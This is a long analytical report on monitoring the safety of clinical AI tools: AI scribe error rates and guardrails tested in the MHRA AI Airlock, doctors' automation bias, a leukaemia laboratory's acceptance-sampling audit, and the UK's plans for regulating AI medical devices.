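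These results come from too few notes to support a safety limit. Even if about 11% of notes had major omissions, a sample of 25 could contain none. The team also tested each new version on the same transcripts as the version it was meant to improve, so they may have tuned the instructions to those consultations. AMLAS calls for a final test on separate data for this reason. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may make different errors.

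The team also graded major errors on a grid of severity and likelihood, much like the NHS grids for clinical risk. The lowest likelihood grade, "very low", covers errors in fewer than 1% of notes. A single error in 25 notes is 4%, so a test of this size cannot show that an error occurs in fewer than 1% of notes. A rate of 1% is also not negligible for a product in wide use. TORTUS AI later sampled 53,681 real consultations in one week, and 1% of those is more than 500 notes.

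*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites hallucination rates of up to 61.6%. It cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

### TORTUS in the AI Airlock

In the AI Airlock programme, the MHRA works with companies to find out how well existing rules suit AI products. TORTUS AI tested two safeguards and wrote up the results itself in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

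One safeguard, the Shell, compares the draft note with its sources and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens anything the clinician types into a free-text box and is meant to block instructions that go beyond note-writing, such as a request for a diagnosis.

The company measured precision, the share of text chunks in a note that the transcript or the typed context supports. It also looked for content outside the product's intended purpose, which is to document care and not to guide it. It used another LLM, GPT-5.2, to judge whether each unsupported chunk could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. If any chunk could, the company counted the whole note as possibly out of scope.

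The company used mock consultations for the simulated tests and added a problematic instruction to each one. For the real consultations, it reran the software in the background, without affecting the patient's note.

| Safeguards switched on | Precision, simulated | Notes possibly out of scope, simulated | Precision, real | Notes possibly out of scope, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.979 | 56% | 0.970 | 39% |
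| Context Guardrail only | 0.984 | 42% | 0.971 | 30% |
| Shell only | 0.997 | 13% | 0.990 | 17% |
| Both | 0.998 | 10% | 0.989 | 20% |

MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) credits "guardrails" with the fall from 39% to 20%, but also reports that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect in real use. Both statements fit the table, where the figure is 39% with neither safeguard, 20% with both and 17% with the Shell alone. The Shell therefore accounts for the improvement.

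Without the Shell, adding the Context Guardrail coincided with a fall in the share of affected notes from 39% to 30%. But the company's statistical test used the share of affected chunks in each note, which barely changed, from 2.9% to 2.8%. With the Shell on, adding the guardrail coincided with a small rise. The company's explanation is that real users rarely try to misuse the software. Only 15% of the real consultations had any typed context. The guardrail may still be worth having for the rare user who asks for a diagnosis, but it was much less useful in everyday practice than the simulated result suggested.

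The Shell's benefit was also smaller in real use, where it cut unsupported text from 3.0% to 1.0%, a reduction of two-thirds, compared with 86% in the simulations. *How the shell supports reliable ai for clinicians*, a page by partner company X-on Health, cites TORTUS AI's figure of about 93% "across detected errors" in more than 150,000 notes. That figure may not include errors the Shell fails to detect.

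It is hard to know how serious the 20% is. In the real notes with neither safeguard, 3.0% of text was unsupported and 2.9% was possibly out of scope. The two measures used different samples, but the figures are similarly close in the simulations. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have judged that nearly every unsupported statement could affect care, whereas the doctors in the 2025 study called 44% of hallucinations major. One flagged statement recorded safety advice that the clinician had not given, and another recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work. A missing exposure history could matter a great deal to a patient with lung disease, but most flags were less specific. In the simulations with both safeguards on, 0.3% of notes had a flag for diagnosis and 1% had one for prescriptions. The remaining flags were classed as "other" and appeared in 12% of notes, which cannot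 be right if only 10% had any flag.

The programme report concludes, based on another product, that an LLM judge is not enough by itself to assure safety. The same caution applies to AI-written clinical notes.

Precision also does not measure omissions. When the Shell deletes a true statement by mistake, precision stays the same or falls very slightly, but the note loses a fact that may be important. TORTUS AI calculates recall, which is meant to capture missing content, but it reported only precision from these tests. It also did not measure how many errors clinicians removed afterwards. If the 20% applied to all the consultations in the one-week sample, about 10,700 drafts would have contained a possibly out-of-scope statement for a clinician to find.

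During the Airlock, TORTUS was a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class, in which manufacturers certify their own products. By June 2026, the company was presenting TORTUS as a Class IIa device and describing an external audit, according to its *Field notes from the team*.

### Is one error in 100 acceptable?

Some members of the Airlock's expert committee thought automated transcription should make fewer than 1 error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. The MHRA therefore says automated transcription should be compared with current practice.

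The argument is hard to settle without knowing what the 100 refers to. The notes in the 2025 study had about 29 sentences each. If errors occurred independently, one error in 100 sentences would mean that about a quarter of such notes contained at least one error. One error in 100 notes would be a much stricter standard, and TORTUS's precision of 0.989 is far from enough to show that it meets that standard.

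Evidence on how clinicians' notes compare with LLM notes is mixed. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' notes averaged 1 error and 4 omissions, and they argue that the best versions of their LLM system did better, although the two studies used different reviewers. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the LLM's. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reported a less favourable result for LLMs in 2024, with reviewers scoring doctors' notes 4.50 out of 5 for patient safety and LLM notes 4.06.

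A fair comparison would set the note a doctor signs after checking the draft against the note the same doctor would have written without the software. Comparing raw drafts with doctors' notes is too harsh on the software, because somebody who was in the room still has to check the draft. But assuming that this check removes every error would be too generous.

The committee proposed replacing a single precision figure with a framework that combines how often errors occur with how severe they are. This is a clear improvement, but clinicians pointed out that they can often judge severity only in retrospect. A penicillin allergy missing from a note, for example, does no harm until somebody prescribes penicillin. A company could grade errors by the worst harm they might plausibly cause, as the 2025 study did, and accept that most of the errors it calls serious will never hurt anyone.

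### Do doctors notice the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two mistakes it causes, following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A doctor using an AI scribe might sign a note containing a false statement or fail to add a missing fact. Missing facts are probably harder to catch, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

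*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
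|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was large, and experience reduced but did not eliminate it. However, the product was imaginary and was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages may not apply to real screening.

Newer trials have tested doctors with language models. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

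Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over six cases, only three of which had planted errors, so the drop on those three was probably about twice as large.

The same trial is also evidence that human checking helps. Doctors in the group with planted errors still chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they were right in roughly 54% to 62% of the flawed cases, depending on whether the adjusted difference is used. A service that followed the flawed recommendations would presumably have got nearly all of those cases wrong.

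Clinicians in the Kenyan clinics described at the start of this report also kept 42% of the language model's harmful recommendations out of the final records, and DERM's second readers caught some cancers the software had missed.

Doctors do not always adopt what a language model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that compared doctors' notes with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as strong evidence against direct copying. The result is reassuring, but it would have been the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show whether they would have caught an error.

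Doctors checking an AI's output can also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to an LLM scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access, so those with access evidently made little use of its better answers.

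A doctor who has just seen the patient knows what the patient said, which should make a false statement in a note easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis. But memory fades, especially if the doctor reviews ten notes together at the end of a clinic. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A scribe that linked each sentence to the relevant part of the transcript might therefore help more than a warning to be careful.

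Researchers are also testing ways to direct doctors' attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained doctors who used ChatGPT-5.1. According to DecenTrialz's copy of the trial registration, the intervention combines information about the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal can help only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Otherwise, a green signal beside a hallucination could make the doctor less likely to question it.

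### How a better scribe can weaken the check

A doctor who has signed 200 good notes in a row, and still has patients waiting, has less reason to read the next note closely than one who finds a mistake in every other note. MHRA reports that workshop participants raised this concern, and concludes that human oversight can change over a product's life, so a company should not treat it as a fixed safeguard. The same problem came up in discussion of Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool for discharge summaries.

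In principle, the decline in checking can outweigh the improvement in the software. Suppose a scribe makes 50 serious errors in 10,000 notes and doctors catch 80% of them, leaving 10. An update cuts the errors to 20, but doctors begin to skim and catch only 40%, leaving 12. The update reduces harm only if doctors still catch more than half of the errors.

Nobody in the Airlock measured whether checking declined, and the evidence from experiments is indirect. The radiologists in Dratsch's study all saw ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to their trust. A decline in checking is plausible enough to justify monitoring, but its size in clinics is unknown.

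Khalil says scribes cut 15 minutes of typing after a consultation to seconds. A careful review takes longer than that, so a clinic that plans its appointments around the full saving leaves no time for it. X-on Health notes that users do not see the Shell's edits. This spares them some work, but it hides which parts of a draft were difficult for the software.

### Measuring the check

Participants in the Airlock suggested monitoring how long clinicians spend on a note and how much of it they change. Both are easy to record, but neither directly measures whether the clinician caught the errors.

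Review time is most useful when it is very short. A note of 29 short sentences takes about a minute to read, so a doctor who approves it in five seconds cannot have read it properly. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because the doctor may have left the note open while taking a phone call.

The extent of editing is harder to interpret. If doctors make half as many changes this year as last, the scribe may have improved, or doctors may have stopped checking its notes. Many changes also concern style. A company could learn more from doctors' edits by running the same automated check on the draft and the signed note. If it finds 100 unsupported statements in a set of drafts and 60 in the signed versions, doctors have probably removed about 40. But the check would miss errors that the software cannot recognise, which are the ones doctors are most needed to catch.

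A clinic could directly measure how well its doctors check drafts by planting errors, as researchers did in the Pakistani trial. It could insert a false statement into a small share of drafts, or delete a true one, and count how many of these errors the doctors correct. About 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate the share they catch to within 10 percentage points. A practice with ten doctors who each see 30 patients a day could plant that many in about seven weeks by altering 1 draft in 100. Getting a similarly precise figure for each doctor would take more than a year.

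A planted error could reach the patient's record, so the software would have to block the note until it had restored the correct text. A fault in that step would create a new hazard. Doctors might also reasonably resent the extra work. Using old or simulated notes would be safer, but doctors who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully than usual. An obvious error, such as a hysterectomy recorded for a man, would test very little. The planted errors need to resemble real ones that a hurried reader could miss, such as "no chest pain" in place of "some chest pain".

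Whichever of these measurements a clinic uses, it would still need to set a level at which it must act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of clinical AI and found that they consistently recommended monitoring after deployment, but that the thresholds for action were poorly standardised. For a scribe, a clinic could derive the level from its cap on serious errors. If drafts contain 20 serious errors per 10,000 notes and the clinic will accept 5 in the signed versions, its doctors must catch at least 75%. If they catch only 50% of planted errors, the clinic must improve the check or find a scribe that makes no more than 10 serious errors per 10,000 notes.

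## A leukaemia laboratory: auditing the negative results

A laboratory at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has decided in advance how many missed cases will trigger an investigation, which few users of clinical AI have reported doing. Every six months, senior staff re-read 84 results that the laboratory reported as negative. If more than one is wrong, the laboratory must find out why.

The laboratory tests patients treated for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of white blood cells called B cells. It checks for the few cancer cells that may remain after treatment, which doctors call minimal residual disease. The result strongly predicts survival, and doctors may also use it to guide treatment, so a false negative could lead a doctor to stop treatment too soon.

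### Why false negatives stay hidden

*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test works. Staff stain a sample of blood or bone marrow with ten fluorescent antibodies, and a machine called a flow cytometer measures about a million cells one at a time. Technologists used to sort these cells into types by hand. Now a neural network labels them in about 12 seconds, and a technologist reviews and corrects the labels before reporting the result. The average analysis time has fallen from 10.5 minutes to 4.2.

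A sample counts as positive if it contains a cluster of at least 20 abnormal cells in a million (0.002%). The network puts all the cells it classifies as cancerous into one group, so a technologist who examines that group can usually spot any normal cells in it. Missed cancer cells, however, could be in any of the normal groups, among hundreds of thousands of other cells.

The laboratory therefore tuned the network to avoid misses, accepting more false alarms. In routine use, the network alone had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 59%, measured against the technologists' final results. It raised false alarms on about four in ten negative samples, and somebody had to clear each one.

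### The validation study

Before relying on the new method, the laboratory compared it with manual analysis on 240 samples. The network and technologist together found all 129 positive samples and cleared 105 of the 111 negative ones, an accuracy of 97.5%. All six errors were false positives, so review does not remove every false alarm. The network alone had an accuracy of 90.4%, and 6% of its negative results were wrong. In one sample it labelled about 400,000 cells from a different cancer, mantle cell lymphoma, as normal, and the reviewer corrected the error.

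The laboratory required an accuracy "not significantly lower" than 97.5%. This is a weak test, because a method passes unless the data show that its accuracy is below that limit. With 240 samples, a method with ten errors would also have passed, and a smaller study would have been even easier to pass. By contrast, the trial of IDx-DR in eye screening had to rule out poor performance.

The laboratory also required a negative predictive value above 97.5%. The measured value was 100%, but finding no mistakes among 105 negative results is compatible with a true error rate of up to 2.8%.

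### How the audit works

The laboratory reports about 74 negative results a month, or 444 in six months. Staff draw 14 of them at random each month, for a total of 84 over the six months. The audit passes if at most one of the 84 is wrong. Seheult and colleagues chose these numbers to give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the reported negatives are correct.

This is acceptance sampling, a method that factories use to judge a batch of goods by inspecting part of it. The calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when someone draws from a limited pool without putting anything back. If *K* of the 444 results are wrong, then:

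> chance of drawing exactly *k* wrong results = C(*K*, *k*) × C(444 − *K*, 84 − *k*) ÷ C(444, 84)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. At least 95% of the results are correct if no more than 22 are wrong, so the case to test is 23 wrong results. The chance of drawing none of them is 0.7%, and the chance of drawing exactly one is 4.0%. The audit would therefore pass 4.7% of the time, slightly less than the 5% the laboratory allows.

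The plan appears to come from blood banking. Seheult and colleagues cite the FDA's *Pre-Storage Leukocyte Reduction of Whole Blood and Blood Components Intended for Transfusion* (2012), which concerns the removal of white cells from donated blood. It recommends 95% confidence that more than 95% of units meet the standard, and its table gives a sample of 84 with one failure allowed for a batch of 450. (For exactly 444, a sample of 83 would just be enough.)

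The statistics transfer well from blood units to leukaemia results, but the 95% figure needs its own justification. It would allow the laboratory to miss residual leukaemia in up to 22 patients in six months, and Seheult and colleagues do not explain why that number is tolerable. The FDA also warns that the conclusion applies only to the batch sampled, so a pass in November does not guarantee the results reported in December.

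### The cost of false alarms

A sample this small often fails a laboratory that meets the limit.

| Wrong results among 444 | Share of negatives | Chance that the audit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 47% |
| 13 | 2.9% | 26% |
| 23 | 5.2% | 4.7% |

With an error rate of 2%, well within the limit, the laboratory would fail more than half of its audits. Even at about 1%, it would fail one in six, and over five years it would have an 83% chance of at least one needless investigation. These investigations take up senior staff's time and could lead the laboratory to retrain a network that was working well. After several needless investigations, staff may also take the next one less seriously.

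The FDA table also includes a plan with a larger sample of 111 cases and two failures allowed, which gives the same protection against a bad batch. Under this plan, a batch with 4 wrong results would fail 5% of the time instead of 16%. If each re-reading takes as long as manual analysis used to, the extra 27 cases would take less than five hours every six months. The network saves about 79 hours over the same period, so the larger sample seems a good use of some of that time.

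### Wrong negatives and missed patients

The audit limits the share of negative results that are wrong. It does not directly limit the false-negative rate, and the two can be very different when the disease is rare, as this invented comparison shows.

| | Disease common | Disease rare |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease whom the laboratory finds | 430 | 4 |
| Negative results | 444 | 444 |
| Negative results that are wrong | 4 | 4 |
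| Share of negative results that are wrong | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| False-negative rate | 0.9% (4 of 434) | 50% (4 of 8) |

The second laboratory misses half of its patients with the disease, but both have the same 84% chance of passing.

At the Mayo Clinic the difference is small, because about half of the samples are positive. Even with 22 wrong negatives, the false-negative rate would be only about 5%. A hospital that copied the audit for a rare disease would need a much stricter limit. The second laboratory in the table found only four patients, so if it had missed one, its false-negative rate would be 20%. It would have to re-read all 444 negative results to show a rate below 5%.

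### The first six months

Between May and November 2024, the laboratory analysed 874 samples with the network. Three senior staff who had not taken part in the original reviews re-read 84 negative cases and confirmed 83, so the audit passed. At that error rate, about five of 444 negative results would be wrong, although the true number could be as high as 22.

Technologists had already caught 13 positive samples that the network missed. Twelve contained unusual cells, and in five samples the cells lacked CD5, a protein normally found on this type of leukaemia cell. The cells in the audit's one false negative also lacked CD5. This is only one case, but it suggests that the same samples may be difficult for both people and software.

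These figures also allow a rough estimate of how well the technologists check the network. If they caught 13 of its misses and overlooked five, they caught 72%. If they overlooked 22, they caught 37%. Both percentages assume that the network had missed every case the technologists overlooked. Few of the systems described so far have even a rough estimate of this kind.

The audit's limit is too loose to guarantee that the human check is working. If the technologists had caught none of the 13, the share of wrong negatives would have risen by about 3 percentage points. If that share had otherwise been zero, the laboratory would still have been within its 5% limit, and the audit would have passed about a quarter of the time.

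At the start of each shift, laboratory staff also run a test file through the software to confirm that it produces the expected output. Another program compares each sample with the training data and raises an alert if the sample looks too different. It flagged 26 of the 874 samples. Seventeen of those came from patients with very high levels of leukaemia, which were uncommon in the training data.

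These alerts count as drift only if five or more samples deviate in the same direction on the same day, which never happened. The laboratory handles about seven of these samples per working day, so the rule requires most of a day's samples to deviate together. That could detect a faulty batch of antibodies, but a gradual change or an occasional rare lymphoma would not trigger it. At most nine of the alerts involved unusual cell types, so they cannot have covered all 12 unusual samples that the network missed.

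The laboratory also records how often technologists correct the network's labels, but it has not set a correction rate at which it must act. No formal trigger for action was met in the six months.

### Is the second expert right?

An audit can find only the mistakes that the auditors recognise. If they recognise 70% of the wrong results they re-read, a period with 23 wrong results would pass the audit about 17% of the time, and the laboratory could claim 83% confidence instead of 95%.

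Experts disagree about this kind of data. *Putting the I in AML*, a 2026 review of AI in another leukaemia, reports that manual sorting results vary between operators, instruments and centres. Four Mayo Clinic technologists were very consistent when they each read 14 old cases four times, but they all started from the network's labels, which probably made them more likely to agree. Their consistency also doesn't show that their readings were correct.

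The auditors in Minnesota examined the same measurements as the original technologists. If the sample contained too few cancer cells, or the antibodies did not distinguish them from normal cells, the auditors would probably miss them too. A genetic test would be a more independent check. *Measurable Residual Disease in Adult Acute B-Lymphoblastic Leukemia*, a review of testing in a related disease, explains that flow cytometry detects proteins on cells, while the two main genetic methods detect other traces of the cancer. Each method can miss cancer that another would find.

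The laboratory's main worry is that a technologist working quickly from the network's labels will overlook cells that a careful reader would see, and a second expert is still a reasonable reference for checking this. The laboratory could test the second expert by mixing some known positives into the 84 cases. Without them, an expert who knows that every case was reported negative may expect to find nothing.

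### How rare this kind of monitoring is

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for studies of clinical AI after its development. Of the 628 records they found, 18 qualified, and only a few monitored a system in live use. Most of the 18 came from high-income countries, and a large share were about radiology. None was a trial of whether one way of monitoring leads to better care than another.

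The review may undercount, because the leukaemia study is not among the 18 even though it appeared nine months before the search ended. The review also left out reports by manufacturers and regulators. But an earlier review reached a similar conclusion. According to El Arab and colleagues' review of reviews, in 2024 Andersen and colleagues found 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI, and only nine described methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Only one source described clinical use of a method for monitoring fairness between groups of patients. In leukaemia testing, *Research advances in the adjunctive diagnosis of acute myeloid leukemia* (2025) found few reports of AI validated in real-world use.

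The studies that do exist show why a single overall score is not enough. El Arab and colleagues describe a model that still ranked patients well after its estimates of their risk had become unreliable. Another study showed that a successful model can appear to get worse. If an alert leads a doctor to prevent the predicted illness, the alert may be recorded as a false alarm, and retraining the model on that record could make it less useful.

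Unlike many hospitals, the leukaemia laboratory had also built its own network and had senior staff available to re-read cases. Seheult and colleagues expect that other laboratories would each have to train and validate a model on their own data. Smaller laboratories would also have to re-read a larger share of their cases. Under the FDA plan with one failure allowed, a laboratory with 100 negative results would have to re-read 65 of them, and one with 50 would have to re-read 43.

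### Judging the harm from each miss

The leukaemia audit counts wrong results but does not examine what happened to the patients. In *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms*, Schinkel, Reijers and colleagues (2026) plan to examine patient outcomes for software that advises emergency doctors whether to take a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The software advises against the test if it predicts less than a 5% chance of a positive result. Its developers agreed on 5% because they considered a higher risk of missing a positive culture clinically unacceptable.

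The team will run the software on past records from a Dutch hospital, where doctors ordered the cultures without its advice. The records therefore already contain the misses, which are positive cultures that the software would have advised against taking. Reviewers will exclude contaminated cultures and patients for whom nobody would use the software, such as those with a suspected heart valve infection.

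Two reviewers will then answer nine questions about each remaining case, such as whether the patient might have received the wrong antibiotic, had unnecessary tests, missed a needed hospital admission or had a worse outcome. If the reviewers strongly disagree on more than two questions, two independent specialists will decide. Schinkel and colleagues expect to review only about 0.6% of cases, because about 11% of cultures are positive and the software has previously detected more than 95% of those.

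This could distinguish a miss that would have made no difference from one that might have killed the patient. But the reviewers have to imagine how doctors would have treated the patient without the positive result. The doctors did receive it and could act on it, so a good outcome in the records does not show that the culture was unnecessary. One of the two reviewers also helped to develop the software. Schinkel and colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians might judge the same cases differently, and that only large randomised trials could measure the harm definitively.

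The protocol has no published results yet. The hospital intends to use the results to decide whether to adopt the software, but the protocol does not specify how much harm would lead the hospital to reject it.

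## British regulation: staged authorisation and monitoring after approval

The British government wants to make monitoring after approval a standard part of regulating AI medical devices. Today most of the scrutiny comes before sale. The manufacturer states the device's intended purpose, which determines its risk class, and an approved body then assesses the device unless it is in one of the lower-risk groups.

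This suits products that stay the same. Lawrence Tallon, chief executive of the MHRA, says the rules developed largely around things like hip replacements and stethoscopes, but AI products "continue to change after the point of authorization" (Eastern Eye, *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*). Many of the changes are deliberate. Manufacturers release new versions, as Epic did with its sepsis model, and hospitals alter thresholds or buy new cameras.

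In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, to recommend a new framework. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, but this did not itself change the law.

### What is already law

| Status | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Post-market surveillance regulations of 2024 | Require manufacturers to monitor their devices in use in Great Britain |
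| Draft in mid-2026 | Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 | Would give predetermined change control plans a legal basis |
| Bill | Health bill | Would allow a new licensing regime for devices |
| Accepted recommendations | The Commission's 44 proposals | Have no legal force until new law or guidance puts them into effect |

Post-market surveillance is the manufacturer's duty to monitor a device's safety and performance once it is in use. The 2024 regulations took effect in June 2025 and put more weight on continuous monitoring and evidence from real patients. But the MHRA acknowledges that regulators still usually act on identifiable incidents, such as an injury, and that some AI systems change in ways that are hard to observe. If a cancer test's sensitivity slips from 95% to 90%, twice as many people with cancer get a negative result, with no visible incident at the time. Manufacturers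 also lack clear guidance on what to monitor, how often, and which signals should worry them.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) sets out the changes a manufacturer may make to a device and the tests each change must pass, and it is assessed in advance. The draft regulations would allow PCCPs only for devices that an approved body oversees, excluding Class I devices and general laboratory tests. This has some logic, because a PCCP saves a manufacturer from repeated outside assessment, and Class I manufacturers already certify their own products. But it also means that nobody outside the company has to agree the pass marks for updates to these devices.

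That gap may be large. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a news article from the health technology site HTN, reports the Commission's finding that many AI products are self-declared Class I devices, so little is known about their risks and benefits. The Commission thinks some of them may need more than self-registration before hospitals use them. Other products fall outside device law altogether. According to HTN, recent MHRA guidance confirms that some software intended only to transcribe consultations, summarise them or draft letters is not a medical device. About 40% of British GPs reportedly use AI scribes.

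The health bill could change who assesses devices. *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that under a future licensing regime the MHRA might assess and license devices itself instead of relying on approved bodies. The bill leaves the details to later regulations.

### The Commission's recommendations

The best-known proposal is staged authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to British learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the manufacturer would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. HTN adds that the first hospitals would gather evidence towards full authorisation, and would have to show that they were ready for AI.

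The NHS's conditional use of DERM for skin cancer already resembles this, although NICE set no numerical conditions. The L-plate scheme would need them, and they would largely determine how long the first stage lasted. As in the eye-screening example, showing that software misses fewer than 5% of cases requires at least 59 people with the disease. If 1 patient in 100 has the condition, that means about 5,900 patients, or about 20,800 for the more forgiving test, which allows five misses. A few months in one hospital might reveal bad photographs or ignored alerts, but would rarely be enough to prove a low false-negative rate.

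The Commission also wants monitoring to continue throughout a device's working life, with more regular performance reports and a clear way for manufacturers to report a decline. This depends partly on clinicians, who can already report problems with medicines and devices through Britain's Yellow Card scheme. Many do not know that the scheme covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, a legal commentary on the Commission's call for evidence.

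Manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators would share responsibility for safety. One recommendation listed in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* is that a manufacturer's contract with a hospital should specify who delivers each risk control. For a sepsis alert, the contract might require the hospital to check alerts within an hour and the manufacturer to report how many cases the model misses. The Commission hopes such contracts will stop frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", a danger that Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" also describes.

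The public would be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including adverse incidents. This would be useful only if it showed how often people used the device. A product with 10 reported incidents in 50,000 uses has a quarter as many reports as one with 40 in a million, but five times the rate. Suppliers to hospitals where staff reliably report incidents would also look worse than suppliers to hospitals where nobody reports anything.

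The MHRA would also gain stronger enforcement powers. HTN mentions fines for manufacturers that break the law, and Eastern Eye reports a proposed power to withdraw approval from products that stop working effectively. To use the withdrawal power consistently, the MHRA would need a definition of "stop working effectively" for each product.

### The government's timetable

The response to the Commission sets out first steps for all 44 recommendations, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon gives the main dates in Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026):

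| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By December 2026 | Draft guidance on PCCPs, including for AI that adapts in use |
| By spring 2027 | Consultation on which software counts as a medical device and in which class |
| By spring 2027 | Detailed implementation plan, with responsibilities and deadlines |
| During 2027 | Work on most of the other guidance, covering topics such as human factors and general-purpose models |
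| Each year afterwards | Progress report |

A board of regulators, health bodies and research organisations will meet every three months to oversee the work. On 23 November, Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), another law firm's overview, still described the framework's details as under development. The MHRA has also opened applications for the third phase of the AI Airlock. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on monitoring devices after sale and managing them safely throughout their use.

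### What the AI Airlock learned about thresholds

The Airlock began as a pilot in April 2024. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applications. They included the TORTUS scribe, but the lessons about thresholds came mainly from the others. Some companies tested their products in practice, while others worked through scenarios in workshops, so much of the evidence is expert discussion rather than measurement.

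One lesson was that a statistically detectable change does not necessarily matter to patients. Suppose a national service sees 20,000 skin cancers a year and its software's sensitivity falls from 95.0% to 94.4%. With that many cases, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The service would miss 120 more cancers a year, which would be alarming if they were melanomas. If they were all slow-growing basal cell carcinomas, the service might reasonably decide that retraining the model was riskier than leaving it alone.

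A small service has the reverse problem. If it sees 50 cases a year and sensitivity falls from 95% to 85%, the number of missed diagnoses triples, yet a standard statistical test would probably not detect the change. This problem is permanent for Eye2Gene, which helps to identify genetic eye diseases. It has few patients, their outcomes can take years to appear, and genetic tests often fail to confirm the diagnosis. For such a product, it might be better to investigate individual errors than to wait for a statistically significant trend.

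Averages can also conceal a group of patients for whom the software works badly. DeepX Health, which makes software for sorting suspicious skin lesions, examined how to monitor performance across skin tones. An invented example shows the problem:

| Patients | Cancers | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 950 | 912 | 96% |
| Darker skin | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

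A monitor with a single limit of 93% would report no problem, although the software misses nearly a quarter of cancers in people with darker skin. A separate limit for each group would reveal the gap, but with so few cases it would also produce more false alarms. DeepX asked whether data from other countries could help. These data would supply more cases, but their value would depend on how similar the cameras, referral routes and mix of cancers were to those in Britain. In its foreword, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) asks readers to view every recommendation in terms of its effect on everyone, not only on the majority, and separate limits for each group are a direct way to do this.

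Octopath, which examines tissue slides for cancer, had a sensitivity of about 91%, with notable variation from week to week that the company attributed to changes in the patient population. Weekly figures are hard to interpret without the number of cases. If a laboratory had 100 positive cases a week and the true sensitivity stayed at 91%, the measured figure would still vary by chance, falling between about 85% and 96% in nearly every week.

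The variation could also be real. Software that alternated between 97% and 85% would average 91%, but it would miss five times as many cases in the bad weeks as in the good ones. The average would not help patients whose slides arrived in a bad week. The laboratory in the example could investigate whenever a weekly figure fell below 85%. Chance alone would produce such a figure about once a year. A true fall to 85% would trigger an investigation in about four weeks out of ten, so the laboratory would usually detect it within a month.

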